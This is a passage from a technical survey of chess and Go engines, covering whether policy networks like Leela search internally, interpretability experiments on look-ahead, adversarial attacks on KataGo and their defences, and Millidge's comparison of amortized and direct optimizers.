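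Miłosz and colleagues also trained the original network directly on puzzle solutions, for the same number of steps. It then solved 96.80% of puzzles it had not trained on, but its rating fell by 258 points. They attribute the fall to training on a fixed set of positions rather than on positions from the network's own games. The network may also have learned to play for tactics that weren't there, because every puzzle contains a winning move and most positions in a game don't.

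Ruoss and colleagues' tournament already contained a hint of this. Leela's raw policy and the largest transformer are rated only 7 Elo points apart, but the transformer solves 95.4% of the puzzles, compared with 88.6% for Leela's policy. The smallest transformer solves about as many puzzles as Leela's policy but is rated 267 points lower.

A single evaluation misses more checkmates as they get longer. The original Chessformer network finds 99.9% of checkmates in one move, 77.2% of those in four and 58.0% of those in five. Self-play tuning raised the figure for mates in four to about 81%, mostly by promoting moves that had narrowly missed being the first choice. In 71% of the positions where the original network chose the wrong move, the right move was its second choice, and the best-solving version trained with the penalty corrected 29% of these. That version corrected none of the 390 positions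 where the original gave the right move less than a 5% probability. A tree search with enough visits can still find such moves because of its exploration bonus.

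## Whether a trained network searches internally

Leela's raw policies find most checkmates in four moves from a single evaluation. Assuming 30 legal moves at each turn, an exhaustive search would have to cover about 20 billion continuations to be sure of the same move. Training must have put something into the network that makes most of this search unnecessary.

A trained network's skill at choosing moves could come from stored judgement, where the network recognizes arrangements of pieces that usually call for a certain move without representing what happens afterwards. It could also come from a compressed search, where some layers work out later moves and others use the result to choose the first one. A network could contain both. Stored judgement should fail on unfamiliar positions, while a compressed search should fail on long sequences of moves.

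### What a fixed number of layers allows

The two Leela transformers that researchers have examined most closely both have 15 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between squares, and a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. A step can use only the results of earlier steps, so one evaluation performs at most 30 steps in sequence, however much arithmetic each one involves. More training changes what the steps compute but not how many there are.

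This rules out a full MCTS inside one evaluation. Each visit depends on the results of the visits before it, so a search of 800 visits is a chain of up to 800 evaluations, or 24,000 steps. A network would instead have to follow many lines at the same time, and it has limited room to store them. After each layer, the smaller of the two networks holds 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 49,152 in total. With 30 legal moves per turn, there are 27,000 lines of three moves (counting each player's turn as one move) and 810,000 lines of four. This is only a rough bound, because one number can carry information about several lines. Still, an internal search would have to ignore nearly all continuations from the start.

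The number of layers is a looser limit on how far the network can follow a single line of moves. If the network used one layer for each move forward and one to pass the result back over each move, 15 layers would cover seven moves, counting both players' moves, which is enough for a checkmate in four. But one layer might recognize a familiar sequence of several moves at once. Extra layers also don't guarantee better tactics, as Ruoss and colleagues found when they tested networks on puzzles.

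### A future move inside Leela's network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed evidence that a strong chess network represents future moves and uses them. The network studied was a Leela policy network with 109 million parameters, which scores each move from the numbers it holds at the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers also store future moves at the squares involved.

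"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles. It dropped the puzzles that a weaker Leela network could solve, since simple patterns might be enough for those, and the ones that the main network failed, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information stored at h4.

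Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on the puzzle, then on an altered position in which a small change, such as removing one piece, makes a different move best. The experimenter then runs the original puzzle again, but replaces the network's numbers for one square at one layer with those from the altered position. If the right move becomes less likely, the network's choice depended on the numbers that were replaced. Jenner and colleagues chose alterations that strongly affected the main network but hardly affected the weaker one, to target whatever the weaker network lacked.

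They measured the effect as a fall in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the right move. At layer 10, overwriting the square that the player's next piece would reach (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Overwriting the most sensitive of the remaining squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's target and the altered square, lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

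Other interventions traced how information moves between squares. Each attention step has 24 heads, and each head has a 64-by-64 table of weights that sets how much information every square takes from every other. One head in layer 12 often moves information from the target square of the player's next move back to the target square of the first. Setting the single weight for that transfer to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

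Jenner and colleagues also found that 78 of the 360 heads follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. In lines longer than three moves, they stopped information from leaving the future square through the heads that match the piece that would land there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to use these heads to work out what a piece would do once it arrived.

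Their last test was a probe, a small classifier that predicts a future move from the network's internal numbers. It computes

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\big(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c\big)$$

where $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the target squares of the first and third moves in the line, $h_y$ is the vector of numbers at square $y$, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. The probe found the third move's target square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% when it read a network with random weights. This is weaker evidence than the interventions, since a network can hold information that never affects its choice.

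Together the tests are good evidence that the network looks ahead along one line in some positions. Jenner and colleagues chose the puzzles to favour look-ahead, keeping only 2.5% of the original set. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects are weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which is what they would call search.

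A network could also pass these tests by storing patterns that span several moves. Suppose it had learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 works when a rook can reach h4. Its choice would then depend on h4, and overwriting h4 would damage that choice, even if the network had no procedure for looking ahead. A look-ahead procedure should be more general, because it also works on new lines, while patterns have to be learned one by one.

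### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves of a line and found mixed evidence of generality. The same head in layer 12 also carries information back from these later squares. It responds to certain arrangements of target squares wherever they occur in the line, which suggests a reusable mechanism rather than a separate rule for each distance. But the seventh move seems close to the limit, since a probe predicts it with low accuracy, though better than a probe on a random network does.

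But the mechanism works only for some kinds of line. In three-move puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, patching any single head had little effect. The head in layer 12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head is more active in other lines. A general search procedure would be less likely to depend on such details.

Cruz also looked for signs that the network weighs alternatives, using puzzles with two good first moves to which the network gave about 50% each. Overwriting the follow-up square of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move, so both follow-ups influence the choice. This doesn't show that the network compares the two lines, because a network that scored each move separately would give the same result. The policy's probabilities add up to one, so lowering either move's score raises the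 other's probability. The head in layer 12 seems to handle each line independently. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Winning moves that later layers override

Both studies intervened inside the network but measured the effect on its final choice. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025) read out a move choice after every layer of the same network. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling that those layers apply, and sent the result to the part of the network that scores moves. Each readout is a complete chess policy, so they entered all of them in a tournament and used a Leela network from Ruoss and colleagues' study to set the scale for playing strength.

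| Last layer used (numbered from 0) | Elo |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1,082 |
| 11 | 1,117 |
| 12 | 1,356 |
| 13 | 1,670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

The last three layers add more than half of the total. The middle layers may contain more than their ratings suggest, because the scoring part was trained to read only the last layer. Still, the middle layers' ranking of the moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking. A search that deepened steadily from layer to layer would probably refine a single ranking instead.

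In some puzzles, an intermediate layer ranks the winning move first, but the full network plays a different move. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles, and they collected 8,648 using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the full network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%. The solution ends in checkmate in 45.6%, and about half of those are mates in two.

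An early layer could solve such a puzzle by luck, because early layers tend to favour captures and 77.9% of the solutions are captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles and found the same patterns as in solved ones, with somewhat smaller effects. They also selected puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the right move ranked first after the second-to-last layer. Cutting the single link in layer 12 removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of these. Look-ahead therefore contributes to some of the forgotten solutions, but in most of these puzzles the move stayed first without that link, supported by other links or by simpler patterns.

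The override happens very late. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move is still first after the final attention step, and only the last feed-forward step displaces it. To find out what changes, Sandmann and colleagues took measures such as king safety and threats from an old version of Stockfish. For a measure $c$, they calculated how much the policy $\pi_\ell$ read out after layer $\ell$ would be expected to change it:

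$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big(c(s_m) - c(s)\big)$$

where $s_m$ is the position after move $m$. Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats. Late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

They then reversed this shift by adding a fixed vector to the network's activations after layer 13 that made the final policy give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose the vector. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Adding random vectors instead helped much less.

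This shows that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but the intervention does more than restore solutions the network had found and then overridden. On the general set, the network solved 519 new puzzles and lost 129. Based on the recovery rates that Sandmann and colleagues report, about 280 of the 519 were forgotten puzzles and about 240 were puzzles that no layer had solved. The vector therefore also makes the network more aggressive in general, which helps on puzzles but, as with Miłosz and colleagues' training on puzzle solutions, may not help in games.

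An ordinary search corrects nearly all of these errors. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which the full Leela engine plays the right first move. In the last column, the move probabilities come from the second-to-last layer, while the position values still come from the full network.

| Search nodes | Full network | Policy from the second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
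| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The zero in the first row is by definition. Interpolating between the rows gives about 27 nodes for the full network to match what the earlier policy achieves with 8. The last layer therefore makes the program need more search in these positions, but it is still useful because it adds about 600 Elo points to the raw policy.

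The search succeeds because it evaluates the position after each candidate move, and those evaluations can outweigh the prior. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's own value estimate is higher after the right move than after the move the policy chose, so comparing the two values would have given the right answer. Each value comes from a fresh evaluation of the new position, so this result doesn't rule out that the policy makes some comparison internally. But whatever the policy computes in one evaluation is a poor substitute for comparing the outcomes.

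The training objective doesn't explain why the network chooses the safe move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, the right move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so training on these positions would have pushed the policy toward it. They suggest that the network prefers safe moves because they are usually right in the positions it trained on, and that this preference carries over to rare positions where the safe move is wrong.

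### Tracing the calculation in BT4

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow the whole calculation in BT4, a newer Leela network, rather than selected squares and heads. They trained substitutes for the network's attention and feed-forward steps. On each square, a substitute expresses the step's result as a sum of 30 "features" from a dictionary of 16,384. Many features have a clear meaning, such as the squares that an enemy rook defends. To test whether a move depends on a feature, they removed the feature and measured the change in the move's probability. They also measured how removing one feature changed others, which gave them a map of how features affect each other.

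The substitutes account for more than 60% of the variation in each step's output, but in some layers the figure is not much higher, so a map can miss part of the calculation. The maps still reproduce the earlier result. In the position with the knight sacrifice on g6, features for a rook attack on h4 feed into the features at g6 that support the sacrifice.

In another example from Lin and colleagues, White can checkmate in one move by capturing on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture. The network does represent relevant facts. Copying the feature for enemy rook defence onto h7, as if the rook guarded that square, lowers the mating move's probability to 9.3%. But removing White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate, raises it to 91.7%. Lin and colleagues trace this to features that make White's position appear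 well defended, which favours a cautious move.

A search of even one move would have played the checkmate with or without the pawn on g2, because it would have tried the capture and found that it ended the game. BT4 instead seems to add up many considerations for and against each move, and an irrelevant one can change which move it picks. One position can't show how common this is, but BT4 also missed about 80 of the 20,000 mates in one that Lin and colleagues tested (0.4%).

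| Checkmate in | Puzzles tested | BT4's accuracy without search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 20,000 | 97.0% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 89.0% |
| 4 | 20,000 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 70.7% |

Accuracy falls as mates get longer, as it should if longer lines are harder to represent, but it doesn't collapse at any length. The size of the decline depends on what counts as a solution. If only the first move counts, the chance of finding it falls to 71% for a mate in five. If every move has to be right, a mate in five takes five correct choices, each with a fresh evaluation. Dividing each accuracy by the accuracy for mates one move shorter then gives the chance of finding the first move, which is 92% for a mate in three, 87% for a mate in four and 91% for a mate in five. Counted this way, a single evaluation hardly gets harder beyond three moves. A network that worked through a line move by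 move until it ran out of layers would be unlikely to show this pattern.

Lin and colleagues also compared the features behind the network's top two moves. Of the features that mattered most to either move, only 7% on average mattered to both. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, removing a feature had a large effect on later features for the same move (67% on their measure) and almost none on those for the other move (2%). BT4 thus evaluates different moves in parallel, with little interaction between them before the final scores.

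### What would show a search

A network that searches scores a move by evaluating the positions that move leads to, whereas one that relies on stored judgement uses features of the current position that have gone with good moves in training. A network that scores each move separately could still be searching, because a program can evaluate several lines independently and compare them only at the end. Choosing the move with the highest score doesn't show that a network searches, since every policy network does that.

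Existing patching experiments can't distinguish search from a stored pattern, because they overwrite information about pieces and squares, which would disrupt either one. A more telling experiment would look for activations that represent how good the position at the end of a line is, and change only those. If the network searches, lowering that evaluation for one line should lower the score of the line's first move by a corresponding amount. The same edit should have this effect for different lines and in unfamiliar positions.

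Another test is whether the network takes the opponent's replies into account. A chess move's value depends on the opponent's best reply, so a search has to represent that reply and use it to evaluate the move. Cruz's probes detected information about the opponent's moves, but neither Cruz nor Jenner and colleagues found that patching the squares of those moves had much direct effect when they were distinct from the squares of the player's own moves. This is weak evidence against a search, because the puzzles all have winning first moves, and hiding the opponent's best defence doesn't make a winning move any worse.

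A more informative test would use positions where a tempting move fails to one good reply, such as the pawn capture in the worked example of MCTS. If the network rejects the capture because it has computed the reply, overwriting the information about that reply should make it play the capture. If it rejects the capture only because similar captures have usually been bad, the same intervention should have little effect.

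## Where equal ratings hide different behaviour

A network that computes the opponent's replies and one that relies on stored patterns could have the same rating, because they would choose the same moves in most positions. They would differ mainly in unusual positions, which hardly affect a rating because they rarely arise in ordinary play.

### An average over ordinary games

Suppose agents A and B each play many games against the same reference opponent, and a certain kind of position comes up in one game in a thousand. A scores 50% whether or not the position comes up. B always loses when it does, but scores very slightly higher than A in the other games.

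| | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Games without the rare position (999 in 1,000) | 50% | 50.05% |
| Games with the rare position (1 in 1,000) | 50% | 0% |
| All games | 50% | 50% |
| Games against an opponent that reaches the rare position 90% of the time | 50% | 5% |

B's advantage in the 999 games is worth 0.35 Elo points, which exactly cancels its total failure in the remaining one. No number of games against the reference opponent would separate the two ratings. But B scores only 5% against an opponent that steers toward the rare position and is otherwise no stronger, a performance about 510 points below B's rating.

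The alternative to an average is the worst case. If $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is the expected score of agent $\pi$ against opponent $\sigma$, the worst case is

$$w(\pi) = \min_{\sigma} u(\pi,\sigma)$$

Finding this minimum exactly requires searching the whole game tree, which is impossible in chess or Go. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead use search and reinforcement learning to train an opponent to beat one fixed agent. The result is only a bound, since a better-trained opponent might win more often. At Go, their opponent beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games when the copy played without search, and in 65% when the copy used 800 search visits per move.

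### Chess positions outside the training data

A network can also face unusual positions without an opponent that looks for them. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's best move in Ruoss and colleagues' Lichess positions. Before training, they removed every position that only a pawn promotion could produce, such as one with three white queens. They then tested the network on those positions and on stranger ones. The program did not restrict the network to legal moves.

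| Positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| More pieces of one type than a game starts with | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

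In the unfamiliar puzzles, the network followed the rules well. Its only illegal moves were with pinned pieces, which may not move because they shield the king. How much of its strategy carried over is harder to judge, because agreement with Stockfish depends on how many good moves a position has. A puzzle has only one, but a player with three queens often has several ways to win, so some of the disagreement may be harmless.

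Full games are a better test. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in two tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, one in ordinary chess and one in Chess960, where the back-rank pieces start in a random order. In ordinary chess the network finished third of six, 105 Elo points above the average of the five engines. In Chess960 it finished fifth, 132 points below the average, a drop of about 240 points relative to the same opponents.

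Stockfish's search works from any starting position, which probably explains most of the gap, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of search. Stockfish's evaluation is partly a neural network too, and nobody tested the transformer with a search added. The transformer is also much weaker than the best one Ruoss and colleagues trained, so a stronger network might adapt better.

In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network finished last, with 31 wins in 250 games as White and 76 in 250 as Black. Its opponents were versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine with the rules of Horde built in. The network was given no information that the objective had changed, so this result combines the effects of lacking search and lacking that information.

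On Lichess, the same network did almost as well in Chess960 as in ordinary chess. It rated above 42.9% of players in Chess960 and 48.5% in ordinary fast chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that humans also depend on familiar patterns and memorized openings, so they get weaker in Chess960 along with the network. The Lichess ratings therefore hide a loss of strength that the matches against Stockfish reveal. (They come from separate pools, and the experimenters couldn't choose the opponents, so the comparison is a rough one.)

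### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The most serious hidden failures are in Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an attacker that trained only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it.

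| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already superhuman at about 128 visits. A search of ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two rows are based on 50 games each, so the true figures could differ from those shown by more than ten percentage points.

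The attacker loses to human amateurs, yet its 97.3% win rate against a superhuman program would put it 620 Elo points above that program. No single rating can describe the attacker, because Elo assumes that playing strength is transitive, and here it isn't. The program's weakness extends beyond one sequence of moves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server.

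### How a search inherits the network's mistake

KataGo's value network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99% for most of a lost game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. KataGo's search relies on the same network, so it can correct the mistake only by reaching positions that the network evaluates correctly.

Suppose KataGo is considering a move that loses the ring. The network gives the positions below it a value of $\hat v = 0.98$ (a 99% winning chance) until the capture, and the true value of $-1$ afterwards. If a share $f$ of the visits below the move gets past the capture, the search's mean value for the move is

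$$Q = (1-f)\,\hat v + f \cdot (-1)$$

A safer move worth 0.90 looks better only once $f$ exceeds 4%. At first $f$ is zero, and it tends to stay there because the network considers every move by the attacker hopeless. When all the options have the same value, PUCT divides its visits in proportion to the priors. If the attacker needs $k$ particular moves to make the capture, and each has a prior of $p$, the first visit to get there comes after roughly

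$$n \approx \frac{1}{p^{k}}$$

visits. With $p = 0.05$, three moves take about 8,000 visits and four take 160,000. Once a few visits have found the capture, the line starts to look good for the attacker and the search returns to it, so the rest of the correction is much faster. This is a simplified model, which ignores the ways KataGo can delay the capture, but it explains why a large increase in search can have no effect for a long time and then suddenly fix a move.

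The experiments fit this account. A Go expert picked ten positions from games KataGo lost, each a position where it had missed its last chance to win when searching with 1,600 visits. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of these positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, and eight with 500,000.

More search also changed the attacks that succeeded. In games that an early version of the attacker won against KataGo with little search, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it. In games that the final version won against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. Two more moves include one more by the attacker, which in the model multiplies the necessary search by 20. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it did not find a winning move even with a billion.

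An earlier attack from the same paper exploited an error that search easily corrects. The attacker, trained with 0.13% of KataGo's compute, tricked KataGo's raw policy into passing while behind on points, then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games this way. But the loss is only two passes away, so a small search finds it, and the attack stopped working by 32 visits.

Leela Chess Zero makes milder errors of this kind. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) compared its evaluations of positions that must have equal value, such as a board without pawns or castling rights and the same board rotated. At 400 visits, the evaluations differed by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, for 0.6% of random boards. In positions from real games, playing Leela's recommended move changed the evaluation by that much 0.2% of the time. At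 least one evaluation in each such pair must be badly wrong.

Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, but many remained. At 1,600 visits, a genetic algorithm that selected positions for inconsistency found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling did.

### Training against the attack

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with a ring. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. But after the researchers trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

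Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks, along with two other defences. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the way convolutions process a board area by area. The table shows how a ring attack trained against each program performed. The last column counts all the attacker's training, including that of the earlier attacker it started from.

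| Program | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits | Attacker's training compute, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure is misleading because the transformer was trained only briefly. Adapting the existing attacker to it took less compute than training the transformer did.

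None of the defences survived a newly trained attacker, though Wu's did stop old attacks. After he added positions from the attacker that won 65% of games against the December network, that attacker won only 3% against the May network. Adapting another attacker to the May network then took less than 1% of that network's training compute. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December network that uses no ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

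The nine-round defence also weakened the program in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the defended program lost 66% of its games to the KataGo network it had started from, a deficit of about 115 Elo points. It had 31% more training compute than that network, counting the compute used to train the attackers. Judged by ordinary play alone, the extra training would appear to have made the program worse, although it made some of the attacks much less effective.

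A different architecture might help more. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional blocks with transformer blocks, which can connect distant parts of the board directly. The original attacker beat their purely convolutional network in 70.4% of games and the mixed network in 23.9%, starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The mixed network was also slightly stronger in ordinary play. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and every earlier defence failed that test.

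### Exchange rates for a particular weakness

Extra search appears to help KataGo less against an attacker than in ordinary play. Between 4,096 and 10 million visits, its expected score against the original attacker rose from 2.7% to 28%. By the same Elo arithmetic as before, that is a gain of about 460 points, or 135 per tenfold increase in search. In games among KataGo networks, the same paper's estimate for an older network between 1,600 and 80,000 visits comes to about 490 points per tenfold increase. The ratio between these rates is uncertain because the search ranges differ and returns in ordinary play may shrink at larger searches. In a more direct comparison, Tseng and colleagues found that their defended programs needed more extra search to beat the strongest attackers than to beat a copy of themselves.

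The value of training varies far more, because it depends on which positions the training covers. Ordinary self-play seems to have done little to protect KataGo from attack. Attackers learned to beat early, middle and late KataGo networks without search, although an attack on one network often failed against another. If more self-play doesn't help against a newly trained attacker, it can't replace any search against that attacker.

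Training on rings had the opposite effect against the original attacker. The May 2023 network had 19% more training compute than the June 2022 network. It won every test game at 32 visits, while the older network lost most of its games at 10 million visits. Against that opponent, a little targeted training helped more than a 300,000-fold increase in search. Most of that benefit disappeared when the attacker was trained again.

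The Hex exchange rate is also an average in this sense. No opponent in Jones's rating pool had trained to exploit a particular agent, so two programs on the same line of equal strength could still have different weaknesses.

The difference matters most when training replaces nearly all of the search. A developer who cuts a program from 32 visits to a raw policy, and makes up the lost rating with training, also removes the search that stopped the passing attack. Cutting from 10 million visits to 4,096 loses much less protection against the ring attack, because the program was already losing most of those games with the larger search.

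## Whether amortized and direct optimizers are different kinds of system

A raw policy and a search can have the same rating and still lose to different opponents. They may be different kinds of system whose ratings happen to match, or they may do the same work at different times and have different weaknesses. The distinction matters to AI safety researchers because different kinds of system might need different precautions.

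### Millidge's case for two kinds

Beren Millidge (2022) argued that amortized and direct optimizers are different kinds of system in his essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, which he wrote at the AI safety company Conjecture. His standard example of a direct optimizer is MCTS. He counts policy networks, language models and almost everything else in current machine learning as amortized optimizers.

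Millidge expects the two to differ even with unlimited compute. A direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem. An amortized optimizer would find the best prediction of the solutions in its training data, and if those are poor, more compute doesn't help. For example, if Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformers learned their training data perfectly, they would reproduce Stockfish's evaluations after 50 milliseconds of search, including the errors. His own example is a language model asked for a textbook from the year 2100. A better model would more accurately imitate what people today might write under that title, rather than produce the real textbook.

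He also expects the two kinds of optimizer to get different returns from compute. A search has to work through a tree that grows exponentially, but it is limited mainly by time and compute, and in chess it needs no data beyond the rules. An amortized player has to see millions of games, and he expects its improvement to follow the power laws known from language models, with sharply diminishing returns.

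A search with enough compute can choose something completely unlike the system's earlier behaviour in situations far from past data. A network can only generalise from its training, and Millidge doubts that neural networks can do this accurately at arbitrary distances from the training data. An amortized system should therefore stay close to its earlier behaviour, and developers could in theory characterise that behaviour before deployment.

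Because of these differences, he thinks amortized systems are probably much safer than direct optimizers. With a direct optimizer of unlimited power, developers can control only the objective, so they have to get the objective right. With an amortized optimizer, they can also shape the training data, and sudden jumps in ability are less likely.

Millidge doesn't expect either kind of optimizer to appear in pure form. AlphaGo already combined the two. He notes that people act from habit in familiar tasks and plan when a task is new and difficult. He guesses that advanced AI will be a mostly amortized hybrid, though he says he is highly uncertain.

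He added in the discussion under the essay that nobody yet had good models of the best trade-off between the two for a fixed compute budget. Jones's equation for Hex, published the year before, is such a model, but only for one small game.

Results from board games don't support all of the differences he describes. In Hex, a tenfold increase in training compute added about as much strength as a tenfold increase in search compute. In chess, Braun found that the gains from search shrank as the search grew. The difference in data is also smaller than it looks, because AlphaZero needed only compute and the rules to generate all of its games.

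Games are also the easiest case for search. Millidge says that planning works best when actions are discrete, their results are predictable, and a program can evaluate a sequence of actions without simulating it to the end. When a program has to predict an uncertain world, small errors accumulate with every step, so practical planners recompute their plan after each action.

### The argument from interchangeability

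The Hex measurements suggest an argument against him:

1. Training can replace search at equal strength, and search can replace training.
2. The network learned from searches, which also took most of its training compute.
3. Training and search therefore perform the same optimization, one before the game and the other during it.
4. A difference in timing is not a difference in kind.

Step 1 holds only within limits. The trade ends at a search of one node, its rate changes near perfect play, and ordinary self-play seems to give little protection against a newly trained attacker. Even a perfect trade would not establish that training and search are the same thing. A farmer can replace some labour with fertilizer at a measurable rate and harvest the same crop, which shows that both contribute to the harvest but not that fertilizer is a kind of labour.

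The form of the Hex trade counts slightly against the argument. If training and search did the same thing, we would expect strength to depend on the sum of training compute and search compute, but it depends on their product. This isn't decisive, because what a network learns in training applies to many positions, and that alone could keep the two amounts from simply adding.

Step 2 is true of AlphaZero's policy network but not of amortized optimization in general. AlphaZero's value network learns from game results, and policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that led to reward, can train a network without search.

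Amortized and direct optimizers could share an origin and still be different kinds of system. A printed table of logarithms comes from the same series that a mathematician would use to calculate a logarithm by hand, and the two methods give the same answer for every number in the table. But if someone needs three more decimal places, the mathematician can continue the calculation, while the table is no help.

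Step 3 has better support, from a mathematical analysis of AlphaZero's search.

### AlphaZero's search as a penalised optimization

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the PUCT formula approximately solves a problem that researchers already used for training policies. Let $|A|$ be the number of legal moves, $n(a)$ the visits to move $a$, and $N$ the total. They add one visit to every move, to avoid dividing by zero, and define the visit shares as

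$$\hat\pi(a) = \frac{1 + n(a)}{|A| + N}$$

With $p(a)$ for the network's prior, the exploration bonus in PUCT becomes

$$c\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt N}{1+n(a)} = \lambda_N\,\frac{p(a)}{\hat\pi(a)}, \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

The analysis then compares the visit shares with the policy $y$ that maximises

$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda_N \sum_a p(a) \log\frac{p(a)}{y(a)}$$

The first sum is the average value of the moves that $y$ would play. The second is a penalty for leaving the network's prior. It is zero when $y$ equals $p$, and it grows without limit as $y$ approaches zero on a move that the network considers possible. Grill and colleagues prove that PUCT always gives the next visit to the move whose visit count raises this quantity fastest. The visit shares therefore track its maximum, which is

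$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\,p(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a position has two legal moves. The network gives A a prior of 0.8 and B a prior of 0.2, but the search values A at 0.1 and B at 0.2. With $c = 1$, the penalty weight after two visits is $\sqrt2/4 = 0.354$, and $\alpha$ has to satisfy

$$\frac{0.354 \times 0.8}{\alpha - 0.1} + \frac{0.354 \times 0.2}{\alpha - 0.2} = 1$$

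The solution is $\alpha = 0.479$, which gives A a probability of $0.283/0.379$, or 75%. The table shows the same calculation for weaker penalties, with the two values held fixed.

| Penalty weight | Visits | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.354 | 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.035 | 800 | 26% | 74% |
| 0.010 | 10,000 | 8% | 92% |

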